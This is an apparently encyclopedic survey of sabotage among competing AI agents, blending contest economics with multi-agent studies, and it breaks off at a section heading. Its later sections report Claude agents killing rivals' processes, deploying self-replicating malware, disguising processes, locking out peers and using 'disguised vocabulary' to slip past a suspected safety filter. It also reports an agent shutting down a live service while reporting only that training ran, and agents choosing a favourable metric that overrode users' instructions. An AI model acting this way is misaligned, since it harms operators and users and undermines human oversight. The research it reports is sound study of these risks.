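# Sabotage of Rival AI Systems in Competitive Multi-Agent Settings

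## What counts as sabotaging a rival AI system

Companies and researchers now have AI systems compete with one another as trading programs on an exchange, pricing programs in online shops, bidders in an auction, players in a game, or coding agents on a shared computer. A system can win by doing its own task better or by sabotage, which means making a rival do worse. Economists have studied sabotage among employees, athletes and firms for decades. Research on sabotage among AI systems is newer and more technical, partly because a single strange input can make a program fail.

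An early case occurred in 1997, when Risto Miikkulainen ended a graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes the entries. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves. One submitted a neural network bred by artificial evolution, which copies programs with small random changes and keeps the copies that do best on a "fitness function", an automatic measure of what the experimenter wants. The network took in the board and put out the coordinates of its next move, and its way of encoding coordinates allowed it to choose squares extremely far from the rest of the game. Networks that made such a move early won many matches, because their opponents stored the board in memory and enlarged it to include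 each new move, so they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

An action counts as sabotage if it benefits the actor by lowering a rival's performance rather than by raising the actor's own. The 1997 network's distant move fits this definition because it neither built a row nor blocked one, and helped the network only by making its opponent crash. Outperforming a rival means winning with a better product, price, move or bid while leaving the rival's ability to compete intact. Economists who study contests draw much the same distinction. In *Sabotage in Contests*, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) use "effort" for resources that a player spends on improving its own chance of winning and "sabotage" for resources that it spends on reducing a rival's chance. They also require sabotage to be deliberate and to bring a material benefit, which rules out harm done purely from spite. The network's move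 brought a benefit but wasn't deliberate, since nothing in the network planned a crash. A definition based on the source of the benefit can cover such a program as well as a trader who plans the harm.

Cheating and sabotage overlap but are not the same. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved program that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the scoring routine gave perfect marks to the program and all its peers. The deletion defeated the scoring routine, but no competitor did worse as a result.

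### Agents, rewards and scores

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals. A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that a developer has given tools, memory and a goal. This lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands, placing bids or writing to other agents.

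A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In an Atari game, for instance, it turns the pixels on the screen into joystick movements. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, while artificial evolution works by selection. Both have the weakness that they settle on whatever behaviour raises the designer's measure of success. If that measure is matches won in a game of five-in-a-row, a win counts the same whether the agent lined up five pieces or its opponent crashed.

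A competition can also be zero-sum or non-zero-sum, and its scoring can be absolute or relative. In a zero-sum competition, such as five-in-a-row, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum competition, both sides can gain or lose together. For example, two shops may both prosper at high prices or ruin each other in a price war. An absolute score depends only on the agent's own result, such as the number of software bugs it fixes, while a relative score, such as a leaderboard rank, depends on how that result compares with those of others. Under absolute scoring with no shared resource, hurting a rival does not improve an agent's score. Under relative scoring, it can help as much as improving oneself. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) traces this point to the economist Edward Lazear's 1989 work on employees who compete for promotion.

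Sabotage harms a rival's performance, meaning how well it does its task. Harm to the rival's result is not enough, because every good move in a zero-sum game hurts the opponent's prospects. A fast runner can take the medal from a slower one without affecting the slower runner's time, but tripping that runner would be sabotage because it makes their time worse.

### Collusion, exploitation and attacks from outside

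Collusion is nearly the reverse of sabotage, because rivals agree, openly or tacitly, to compete less, usually at the expense of customers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit, sold goods bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's listed prices to the penny. No seller became worse at selling in either case.

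Sabotage and collusion can occur together. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated scientific conferences whose reviewers also submit papers and so compete with the authors they judge. A reviewer could mark down a competitor's paper, which is sabotage, or give an ally's paper the top score, which is collusion. Allies had reason to do both, because when one of them sabotaged a competitor's paper, the acceptance slot this freed might go to any of the others.

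Exploiting a rival's existing weakness is harder to tell apart from sabotage. For example, a five-in-a-row player might discover that its opponents never look more than three moves ahead, and set traps four moves deep. The opponents play as well as they ever do, and lose to better play. The distant move in the 1997 tournament also relied on an existing flaw, the ever-growing board, but it left a working player unable to play at all. This difference in the effect on the rival will not settle every case, since a clever trap may also push an opponent's model into blunders that it would never otherwise make.

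Attackers from outside the competition may use the same techniques as competitors. A criminal who crashes a trading program to extort money from its owner does the same damage as a competing firm that crashes it to win its trades. But changing the prizes or scoring can remove a competitor's motive and would not affect the criminal's, because the criminal's gain does not depend on who wins the competition.

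### Would the action pay if the rival did no worse?

A simple test that follows from the definition is whether the action would still benefit the agent if the rival's performance stayed the same. Let D be the agent's net direct gain from the action with the rival's performance held fixed, and let H be its gain from the rival's drop in performance. The action is sabotage when D is zero or negative and D + H is positive. The distant move, for example, would have wasted a turn against opponents with a fixed memory. An organiser could check this by replaying the match with patched opponents, an experiment that is seldom possible with human competitors.

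An earlier version of this test comes from American antitrust law. In the testimony *Exclusionary Conduct*, Pate (2005), a lawyer who had recently left the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended a "no economic sense" standard. Under this standard, conduct wrongly excludes a rival only if it would make no business sense apart from its tendency to reduce competition. Pate favored it mainly because a firm can apply it to its own plans in advance, with information it already has, whereas fully weighing effects on consumers is too difficult for firms and juries.

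A price cut usually passes the test because it brings in customers even if the rival's goods, costs and prices stay the same, so D is positive. It does take sales from the rival, but *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail* (2007) rejects as perverse any rule that would forbid price cuts and better products for that reason. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) likewise allow a firm to become dominant on its own merits. A price below cost is different if it makes sense only as a way of driving a rival out. In *Sacrifice, Extreme Sacrifice, And No Economic Sense*, the economist Aaron Edlin criticizes the standard using a case between these two, in which a firm could charge a high price but picks a low one solely to keep newcomers away. The test, read literally, condemns the low price, even though customers benefit from it and newcomers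 are no less able to offer a lower one.

A bluff raises the same problem. A large bet on a weak poker hand pays only if the opponent folds a better one, which makes D negative and H positive, yet few players would call it sabotage. Blocking an opponent's row in five-in-a-row also helps only because the row fails. The remedy is to hold fixed the rival's ability to play, not the success of each of its moves. Judging bets is part of what poker measures, and a bluff leaves that ability intact. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), a system that builds games to draw out particular behaviours from AI models, tells players each game's norms beforehand so that the behaviour in question can be distinguished from "ordinary competent play". That works in a designed game, but in an open negotiation between language-model agents nobody may have stated the norms, and it is harder to distinguish a bold false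 claim from prompt injection, which is text planted so that the other side's model will treat it as an instruction.

A false order, by contrast, clearly fails the test. In spoofing, a trader offers to sell a large quantity but intends to cancel before anyone accepts. The trader earns nothing from the offer itself and profits when other traders misread the supply and deal at a bad price. The better view is that an exchange lists offers so that traders can act on them, not to reward traders for spotting fakes. Someone who thinks traders should see through fake orders will instead class spoofing with bluffing, which it does resemble.

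The killed process is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Stopping a rival's program merely to finish ahead of it is sabotage on any reading, but an agent may instead want a resource that the program is using. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks in 268 cases where a resource they needed, such as graphics-card memory or a meeting room, was already in use. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing one failed. One agent, asked to start a training job, shut down a live service to free the graphics card and reported only that training was running. The agent would have gained just as much if the service could have carried on elsewhere, which suggests seizure rather than sabotage. But if the service could only carry on by keeping its memory, the agent would have gained nothing without making it fail, which suggests sabotage. Both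 readings are reasonable. *ClashBench* uses a separate term, "destructive resource preemption", and it seems wise to keep the two ideas apart unless the rival's failure is itself worth something to the agent, although the owner loses the service either way.

Critics of the antitrust version have a more damaging example. Edlin imagines a firm that blows up a competitor's plant with surplus dynamite and so avoids paying to dispose of the dynamite. The explosion is now profitable even if the competitor suffers no harm, so the firm passes the test. *Competition And Monopoly*, a report that the U.S. Department of Justice withdrew in 2009, raises a similar worry about conduct that would earn one dollar even without the tremendous harm it does to competition. The same problem could arise with software, where an attack may use almost no resources and bring a trivial side benefit, such as a little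 freed disk space. The size of D relative to H therefore matters as well as its sign, and so does whether the rival can still compete as well as before. The newcomer facing a low price and the poker player still can, but the owner of the ruined plant cannot.

### Five routes to harm

An agent can damage a rival's software by stopping its processes, locking its accounts or exhausting its memory. It can also use moves or messages that make the rival's model choose badly while the software runs normally. It can send false market signals so that the rival misjudges supply, demand or price. It can make the rival's inputs, bids or operations more expensive. It can damage the rival's standing with the buyers, judges or ranking systems that choose between competitors.

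Economists have used a coarser list. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2012), an earlier version of the 2015 survey, named three means of sabotage: making a rival's efforts less effective, raising the cost of those efforts, and denying the rival resources. A list for AI systems should separate attacks on software from attacks on decisions because the defences differ. A memory limit would have kept the 1997 players from crashing but would not have helped them judge a position better. An attack can also involve both, as in that tournament, where a legal move in the game crashed the players' software.

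### Ordered, learned and chosen sabotage

The same act can have different origins, and the remedy depends on the origin. Sometimes a person orders it. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe how, in the 1890s, John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed special salesmen who followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders. If an agent is told to do the same, responsibility starts with whoever wrote the instruction. Permission can matter almost as much as an order. When Xie and colleagues explicitly told agents that they were allowed to stop local processes, more of them disrupted existing tasks. Telling agents to leave those tasks alone reduced the disruption but did not end it.

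Sabotage can also be learned from reward. In the 1997 tournament, the network learned to crash its opponents because it was selected for wins, though nobody had told it to. The way to fix this kind of behaviour is to repair the competition or change what the training rewards.

A language-model agent may instead turn to sabotage without being told to, while pursuing another goal, as when Claude models with conflicting orders to rewrite one program began disabling one another. Gu and colleagues told five models from different developers only to "play to win" in 33 game scenarios built to tempt them into sabotage, and the models attempted it in 43.1% of episodes. This rate describes behaviour under temptation rather than in ordinary use, because the designers had tried to remove games in which normal play was enough to win. They also defined sabotage as any deliberate reduction of another agent's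 ability to reach its objective, including by withholding resources, which is broader than a definition based on benefit.

The line between learned and chosen sabotage is not sharp, because a language model's inclinations also come from training. The distinction is whether reward in this particular competition produced the behaviour. A conference simulation by Li and colleagues offers some evidence that sabotage can occur without such reward. They used agents based on two language models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and told the members of a reviewing ring to count only their own accepted papers, which removed the ring's shared reason to mark outsiders down. DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39% of the time when they had the chance, against 12% for reviewers outside the rings, and Qwen members 26% against 15%. Simple numerical agents that maximised the same payoff showed no such gap, so payoffs alone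 do not account for what the ring members did. The simulation was small, and it listed sabotage among the available options, so it shows little about whether agents would think of sabotage unprompted.

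## When sabotage pays: prizes, rank and scarce resources

Personnel managers often argue for keeping pay differences small because this reduces disharmony among workers, even though the better workers may resent it. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) gave this argument an economic basis. When rewards depend on how workers perform relative to one another, a wide gap between the winners' and losers' rewards gives each worker a reason to hinder the others. The same reasoning applies to any contestant whose behaviour responds to rewards, including a computer program.

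### A tournament between two contestants

Suppose two equally able contestants compete for one promotion. Each chooses an amount of effort, e, which raises its own output, and an amount of sabotage, s, which lowers the other's. Luck adds or subtracts a random amount, ε. The outputs are

q₁ = e₁ − s₂ + ε₁ and q₂ = e₂ − s₁ + ε₂.

The higher output wins. Rearranging the terms, the first contestant wins when

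(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > ε₂ − ε₁.

A contestant's effort and sabotage enter this condition only as a sum, so lowering the rival's score by one unit affects the ranking exactly as much as raising one's own by one unit.

The value of that unit depends on two numbers. The first is the prize gap D, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. This D is not the direct gain D used in the earlier test for sabotage. The second is g, the probability density of the noise difference at zero, which measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning when the two are otherwise level. If g is 0.05, a one-unit lead raises that chance by about five percentage points. An extra unit of effort or sabotage therefore brings an expected gain of gD.

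Effort costs ce²/2 and sabotage costs ks²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before: about ce for effort and ks for sabotage. A contestant keeps adding to each until the extra cost equals the extra gain, which happens when ce = gD and ks = gD. Because the two contestants are alike, they make the same choices and neither leads. The result is an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its own choices alone:

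e = gD/c and s = gD/k.

Average output per contestant is e − s. With g = 0.05, D = 100, c = 1 and k = 2, effort is 5 and sabotage is 2.5, so each contestant's sabotage destroys half of what the other produces. The table compares this case with a smaller prize gap and with a lower k, which makes sabotage easier.

| Case | Prize gap D | Sabotage cost k | Effort e | Sabotage s | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
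| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half the prize gap | 50 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Cheaper sabotage | 100 | 1.25 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Halving the prize gap halves both sabotage and effort, so smaller gaps are an imperfect remedy. Easier sabotage leaves effort unchanged but destroys more of what it produces. If k fell below c, the formula would give a negative output. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, reach that result in a model largely based on Lazear's, for workers they call hawks, who find sabotage easier than work. They attribute the negative figure to their simple production formula, so the result is best read as showing only that sabotage can destroy most of what a contest produces.

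With this sabotage, each contestant still has an even chance of winning, just as if both had abstained, but in the starting case each spends 6.25 on it. A contestant that stopped alone would be worse off, because it would save 6.25 but fall 2.5 units behind, which would cut its chance of winning by roughly 12.5 percentage points and its expected winnings by about 12.5.

Under ks²/2 the marginal cost of sabotage starts at zero, so the model predicts some sabotage whenever there is a prize gap. If instead even the first attempt risks disqualification, a contestant may do best not to sabotage at all. For software agents, k could be very low if one command can stop a rival's process, or very high if the organiser logs every command and bans offenders.

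### Bystanders share the gain

In a contest with more than two contestants, sabotaging one rival also helps all the others, without any effort of their own. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbying groups that could either improve their own case or damage a particular rival's. Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is mainly to be expected in contests with few contestants.

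The effect appears in a contest where each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total output. If two contestants each have an output of 1 and one halves the other's output, its own chance rises from 1/2 to 1/1.5, or 2/3. With three such contestants, halving one rival's output raises the saboteur's chance only from 1/3 to 1/2.5, or 2/5, and the other rival's chance rises by the same amount. The table shows that the gain from extra effort shrinks much less as the number of contestants grows.

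| Equal contestants | Chance at the start | After halving one rival's output | After raising own output by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | 60% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 40% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 14.3% |

If sabotage and effort require the same resources, sabotage yields the larger gain with two contestants. Effort yields slightly more than sabotage with three contestants and about eight times as much with ten.

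The argument assumes that sabotage hits one rival at a time. If an attack slows a shared server for everyone except the attacker, no bystander benefits. In a field of three, halving both rivals' output takes the attacker from 1/3 to 1/2, as large a gain as in a contest of two. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports that the number of contestants had virtually no effect on behaviour in the pair's earlier experiments. This may be because each act of sabotage in those experiments lowered every opponent's output.

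Sabotage can be worthwhile even in a contest with many entrants. If only two of a hundred entrants have a real chance of winning, each of the two faces something close to a duel. Sabotage can also take so little effort and carry so little risk that even a small gain justifies it. Both conditions seem to have held at Threadless, an online community whose members submit designs to contests and rate one another's entries. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, analysed 38 million ratings that 75,000 people gave to more than 150,000 submissions over ten years. Rating was anonymous, so members could mark down a competitor with little effort or risk.

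Members did not enter every contest, so the researchers could compare ratings from people with and without an entry at stake. Less skilled entrants promoted their own work and left rivals alone. As their skill rose, entrants began marking down their closest competitors, while being lenient towards designers who posed no threat. Sabotage therefore occurred even in a field of thousands, and it was aimed at the few rivals whose loss would help the saboteurs most. Low-skilled targets became less likely to enter again, while high-skilled targets became more likely to.

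### What people do as the prize grows

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so most of the evidence on prize gaps comes from laboratory experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them into groups of one employer and three workers, which stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total pay and the gap, from 0 to 192 points, between the winner's prize and the equal prizes of the two losers. Each worker then chose an effort level up to 100 and a sabotage level up to 50. Both effort and sabotage cost the worker money, and each point of sabotage took one point off the output of each of the other two workers. In the basic version, the instructions avoided loaded words and asked workers to pick "numbers A and B".

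Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, as Lazear's model predicts, though less steeply. For each extra point of gap, the students added 0.110 points of effort, a little over a third of the predicted 0.292, and 0.041 points of sabotage, about half of the predicted 0.083. Because each point of sabotage affected two people, the employer gained little from the bigger prize. Output rose by 0.030 per point of gap, compared with a predicted 0.125.

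The students also sabotaged one another when the prize gap was zero. Wages in those rounds were fixed and equal, so the students had nothing to win and sabotage cost them money. Its level still averaged 5.7, against 11.0 in rounds with a prize gap. Spite, boredom or error might explain this. Under a definition that requires a benefit to the actor, those 5.7 points aren't sabotage. Researchers who measured behaviour only under a large prize gap would wrongly attribute all 11.0 points to the incentive.

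Other parts of the experiment showed effects that the simple model leaves out. Workers put in more effort when the total wage was larger, but they did not sabotage less. Harbring and Irlenbusch explain that extra effort both repays a generous employer and helps to win the prize, whereas giving up sabotage would repay the employer but lower the chance of winning. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 when the instructions referred to employers and employees and called the destructive choice "sabotage".

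Letting all four players send messages to the group had a bigger effect, cutting average sabotage to 4.4 and raising effort from 34.3 to 43.6. Much of this came from employers changing the contest by setting equal wages. They did so 60% of the time when they could talk to their workers, compared with 29% without messages, and the workers responded with high output.

Sport offers some evidence from outside the laboratory, because referees record fouls. Amegashie's overview reports that fouls increased in Spanish football after the reward for a win rose from two league points to three. It also reports that judo fighters used more sabotage after a 2009 rule change reduced the penalty for it. Weaker fighters were more likely to sabotage, and stronger fighters were more likely to be targeted. The football rule changed D and the judo rule changed k, and sabotage moved in the predicted direction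 in both cases. Fouls are a rough measure of sabotage, however, since a defender may also foul through clumsiness or from trying harder.

In the model, g, the value of a small lead, is highest between near-equals, because a contestant far ahead or far behind is unlikely to change places whatever it does. British horse racing fits this prediction. Some races are handicaps, in which the better horses carry extra weight to even out the field, and jockeys interfered with other horses more often in these races. The same reasoning suggests that sabotage among AI systems would be most likely between agents of nearly equal strength, especially where luck plays little part in the result.

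### Learning agents and scarce apples

An agent scored only on what it collects, not on its rank, can still gain from a rival's failure or absence if both draw on the same limited supply. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a small video game around this situation in their 2017 paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*.

In the game Gathering, two players move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. Collected apples grow back after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no points. The researchers wrote that the only possible motive for it was competition over the apples, which makes it a clear case of sabotage.

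Each player learned separately by trial and error over 40 million steps, using a neural network that estimated the future reward from each available action. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game after a hit. Players fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were so plentiful that one player couldn't pick them all, players had no motive to attack and didn't learn to.

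The researchers then matched peaceful players against aggressive ones and compared their rewards. In most of the settings that posed a dilemma, the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. When two aggressive players met, they typically took turns knocking each other out, so each got some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player never got against an aggressive one.

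Players that gave more weight to future rewards also attacked more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the player can pick apples undisturbed. Players with larger networks attacked more as well. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, where wolves earned more by hunting together, cooperation was harder to learn, and wolves with larger networks cooperated more. Greater capacity thus helped the players learn whichever difficult strategy the game rewarded, but did not make them more hostile in general.

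The *Gathering* result is old and comes from small networks trained from scratch in the same game they were tested in. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested language models in a comparable simulated world, where agents moved around looking for energy and could share it, reproduce or attack one another. They shared when energy was abundant. Under extreme scarcity, only the larger models became aggressive, with attack rates above 80%. The pattern resembles the one in Gathering, but no reward had trained these agents to attack in this world. The evidence for sabotage is also weaker than in Gathering, because the attack rate alone doesn't separate seizing energy from removing a competitor.

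### Do language models follow the theory?

A direct test of Lazear's model on language-model agents would let them sabotage rivals at a known cost, vary only the prize gap, and measure both effort and sabotage. Several recent studies test related questions.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) had language models compete in debates and looked for behaviour such as aggressive language and open ambition to win. Increasing the number of debaters from four to ten did not significantly change this behaviour. This is only weak evidence against Konrad's effect, which concerns harm aimed at one rival among several, because an aggressive tone need not harm any particular rival. The judge mattered more than the number of debaters, and the models behaved competitively less often with a fair judge.

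In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the prize gap. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds. Each always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system, but each agent's own revenue came only from its own finished tasks, so helping neither raised nor lowered it. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and always answered requests completed about 204 tasks.

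Eight language models, all from 2025, fell short of the program's total by very different amounts. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of it, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. General ability did not predict the results. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could evidently do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. In its written reasoning, o3 often described information as leverage, and in one note it called a piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Paying senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output.

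The researchers call such withholding sabotage, but it doesn't meet the definition used here because the agent gained nothing from it. The result doesn't contradict the tournament model, which makes no prediction about an agent whose own payoff is the same whether or not it helps. The study does show that an agent may treat colleagues as trading partners or opponents even when neither its instructions nor its payoffs call for it, and this could make sabotage more likely when there is a real prize.

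The agents may not always have withheld on purpose. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and reached half of the optimum, but it fell to 17% once the system sent every possible request automatically. Either unwillingness to help or an overload of requests could explain that figure. The evidence for deliberate withholding is stronger for o3, which mentioned withholding or leverage in 39% of its written reasoning entries, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

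By contrast, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that agents cooperated more than equilibrium theory predicts. The agents ran on a version of Google's Gemini Pro and played two standard games. In the first, they bid for network capacity and received it in proportion to their bids, as in the bystander example. In the second, a Cournot game, each agent chose how much to produce, and higher total production reduced everyone's profit per unit.

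An agent told to consider only the current round played the selfish best response, and repeated play settled at the equilibrium. With many rounds and a suitable prompt, agents did better than the equilibrium. In one two-player production game, both agents began at the equilibrium quantity of 5. One then cut back to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75, the quantity that maximised their joint profit. By the game's formula, each agent's profit rose from 25 to about 28.

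The prompts partly explain the cooperation. In the prompt they print for cooperative play in the bidding game, Yao and colleagues tell the agent that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and advise it to signal its willingness to cooperate and to punish exploitation. When the prompt only set a goal over many rounds, agents changed their choices slowly and the outcome depended on where they started. The study therefore shows that a language model can carry out a cooperative strategy when someone points it out, but not that it naturally prefers to cooperate.

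The evidence on restraint from sabotage is even weaker, because neither game had a move whose only use was to damage a rival. The closest behavior was retaliation. When the researchers made one player suddenly produce 5.625, the agent responded by producing 5, although about 4.7 would have maximized its profit against that quantity. The extra output reduced the agent's profit by about 0.1 and its opponent's by about 1.8. So the agent would accept a small loss to inflict a much larger one, at least on a rival that had broken an understanding, and it returned to 3.75 once the rival backed down. Because the agent stood to gain from renewed cooperation, this is better described as punishment than as spite, which motivates some costly bidding in auctions.

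Cooperation also weakened as the end approached. In the ninth of ten rounds an agent raised its production to 4.5, and in the last round it played the purely selfish best response. Harbring and Irlenbusch found that the benefits of letting students talk also disappeared in the final round. In both cases good behaviour seems to have depended on the prospect of meeting again, which two agents bidding once for the same contract would not have.

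## Disabling a rival's software and locking it out

To disable a rival's software, an agent must be able to alter something the software depends on. Two shops' pricing programs normally run on separate servers, so one could stop the other only by breaking in, which computer-misuse law generally forbids. Agents that share a computer may not need to break in. One may be able to stop another's running programs, and with administrator rights it can close the other's account. It can overwrite the other's work in a shared code repository, or use up a shared quota, such as a service's limit on requests per minute.

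Agents that work for different people increasingly share resources in this way. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) mention products that let several people's agents add to one restaurant order or work in the same team's chat channels. They built four simulated environments of this kind. The group did worse in all four when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some agents overrode other users' requests.

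Agents can also shut one another out of a shared resource through congestion, without any sabotage. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through and gained nothing from the others' failures.

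### Three agents and one backend

In another experiment that Anthropic published with this one in August 2026, the agents did set out to stop one another. Three copies of the same Claude model each worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves like a separate one. A fourth held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server and answers requests. The backend was written in Python, and Anthropic told one copy to migrate it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

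The backend could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could finish its task. The agents also had root access, meaning administrator rights that let them change almost anything on the machine, including other users' accounts.

When an agent deployed its own version, it replaced whatever another agent had deployed. The other agent then found its work gone and had to guess why. The correct explanation was harmless, because the first agent was just following different instructions, but all the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and attack the others' work.

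The attacks grew more aggressive as the episodes went on. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly searched for competing processes and stopped them. Anthropic describes some of what they deployed as self-replicating malware, or harmful software that copies itself. Agents also disguised their actions. One Opus 4.6 agent, assigned to Rust, planned to have its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would misidentify it as the TypeScript agent's own. An Opus 4.8 agent made its process-killing program look like a routine health monitor. Such disguises also make it harder for the machine's owner to work out which agent did what.

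In many runs, one agent ended the fight by removing the others' administrator rights, locking their accounts or blocking their remote logins. In its written reasoning, a Mythos Preview agent considering locking the others out called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the service unusable for everyone.

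### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. In the fourth outcome, the conflict was never settled.

The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. Most of their episodes ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved when the four hours ran out. Anthropic attributes this to the models repeatedly failing to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce.

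In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, wrote apologies into the project's files or its record of changes, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent, which had disguised a background program, wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended, so it is not a rate of peaceful behaviour. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, and Anthropic counts these runs as truces. It also says that Mythos-class models often locked out the others before resolving the conflict productively, and concludes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner without being better at coordinating. On a live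 service, an hour-long lockout may do most of its damage to the owner before it is reversed.

### A contest on favourable terms

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by proposing to compare the application's performance in each of the three languages and keep the fastest version. This replaced a fight over access with something close to trying to outperform each other, since each agent could still compete.

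The agent assigned to Rust wrote in its reasoning that Rust would probably win such a comparison, and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

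Choosing a favourable measure is not sabotage, because it leaves the rival versions as fast as before. But it can decide the result, and the other agents may not notice. Speed was also only one possible reason to prefer a language. A user might have asked for Go because the company's programmers know it, which a speed test would not measure.

A blog post about the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement they had no part in. At least two users were bound to be disappointed, though, because the three instructions were incompatible. The stronger part of the objection is that the agents that held a contest chose the language themselves, instead of leaving the choice to people as the agents that stopped and asked for human help did.

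### Mathematics problems in a shared directory

The blog post's main reservation is that Anthropic built the conflict into its experiment. Researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and granted the root access, a combination that is rare in normal use. The post therefore treats the experiment as a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates and ends but not how often one begins.

A conflict that nobody designed partly answers this objection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports on testing of the two models, describes the conflict in a section on monitoring the company's internal use. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 agents some mathematics problems. A fault in the launch software started some of the agents in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests.

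Many of these agents killed the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being killed. Some started new processes under disguised names or launched what they called "decoy" processes. Others wrote background programs to kill duplicates. These methods closely resemble those in the migration experiment, but here the agents' tasks did not conflict, and they competed only for resources.

Some agents also mistook their opponent for an automated safety filter that read their reasoning and stopped processes when it found certain keywords, so they switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This is worrying in a different way from killing a rival's processes, because the agents were trying to get around what they believed was a safety control.

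Anthropic observed only one such conflict, and lists these fights among behaviours that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. That figure is a poor guide to how often agents fight when they share a workspace, since most completions presumably came from agents that were not accidentally sharing one. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the migration experiment, but does not say which one. The system card came out two months earlier and also uses the phrase "turf wars", so the two may be connected.

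Agents that share a workspace do not always fight. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase towards a common goal. They sometimes accidentally overwrote one another's changes, which wasted effort, but they still produced a 100,000-line compiler. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most collisions by keeping to their own files. The agents in the migration experiment could not do that because there was only one backend to replace.

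### Striking first out of fear or for gain

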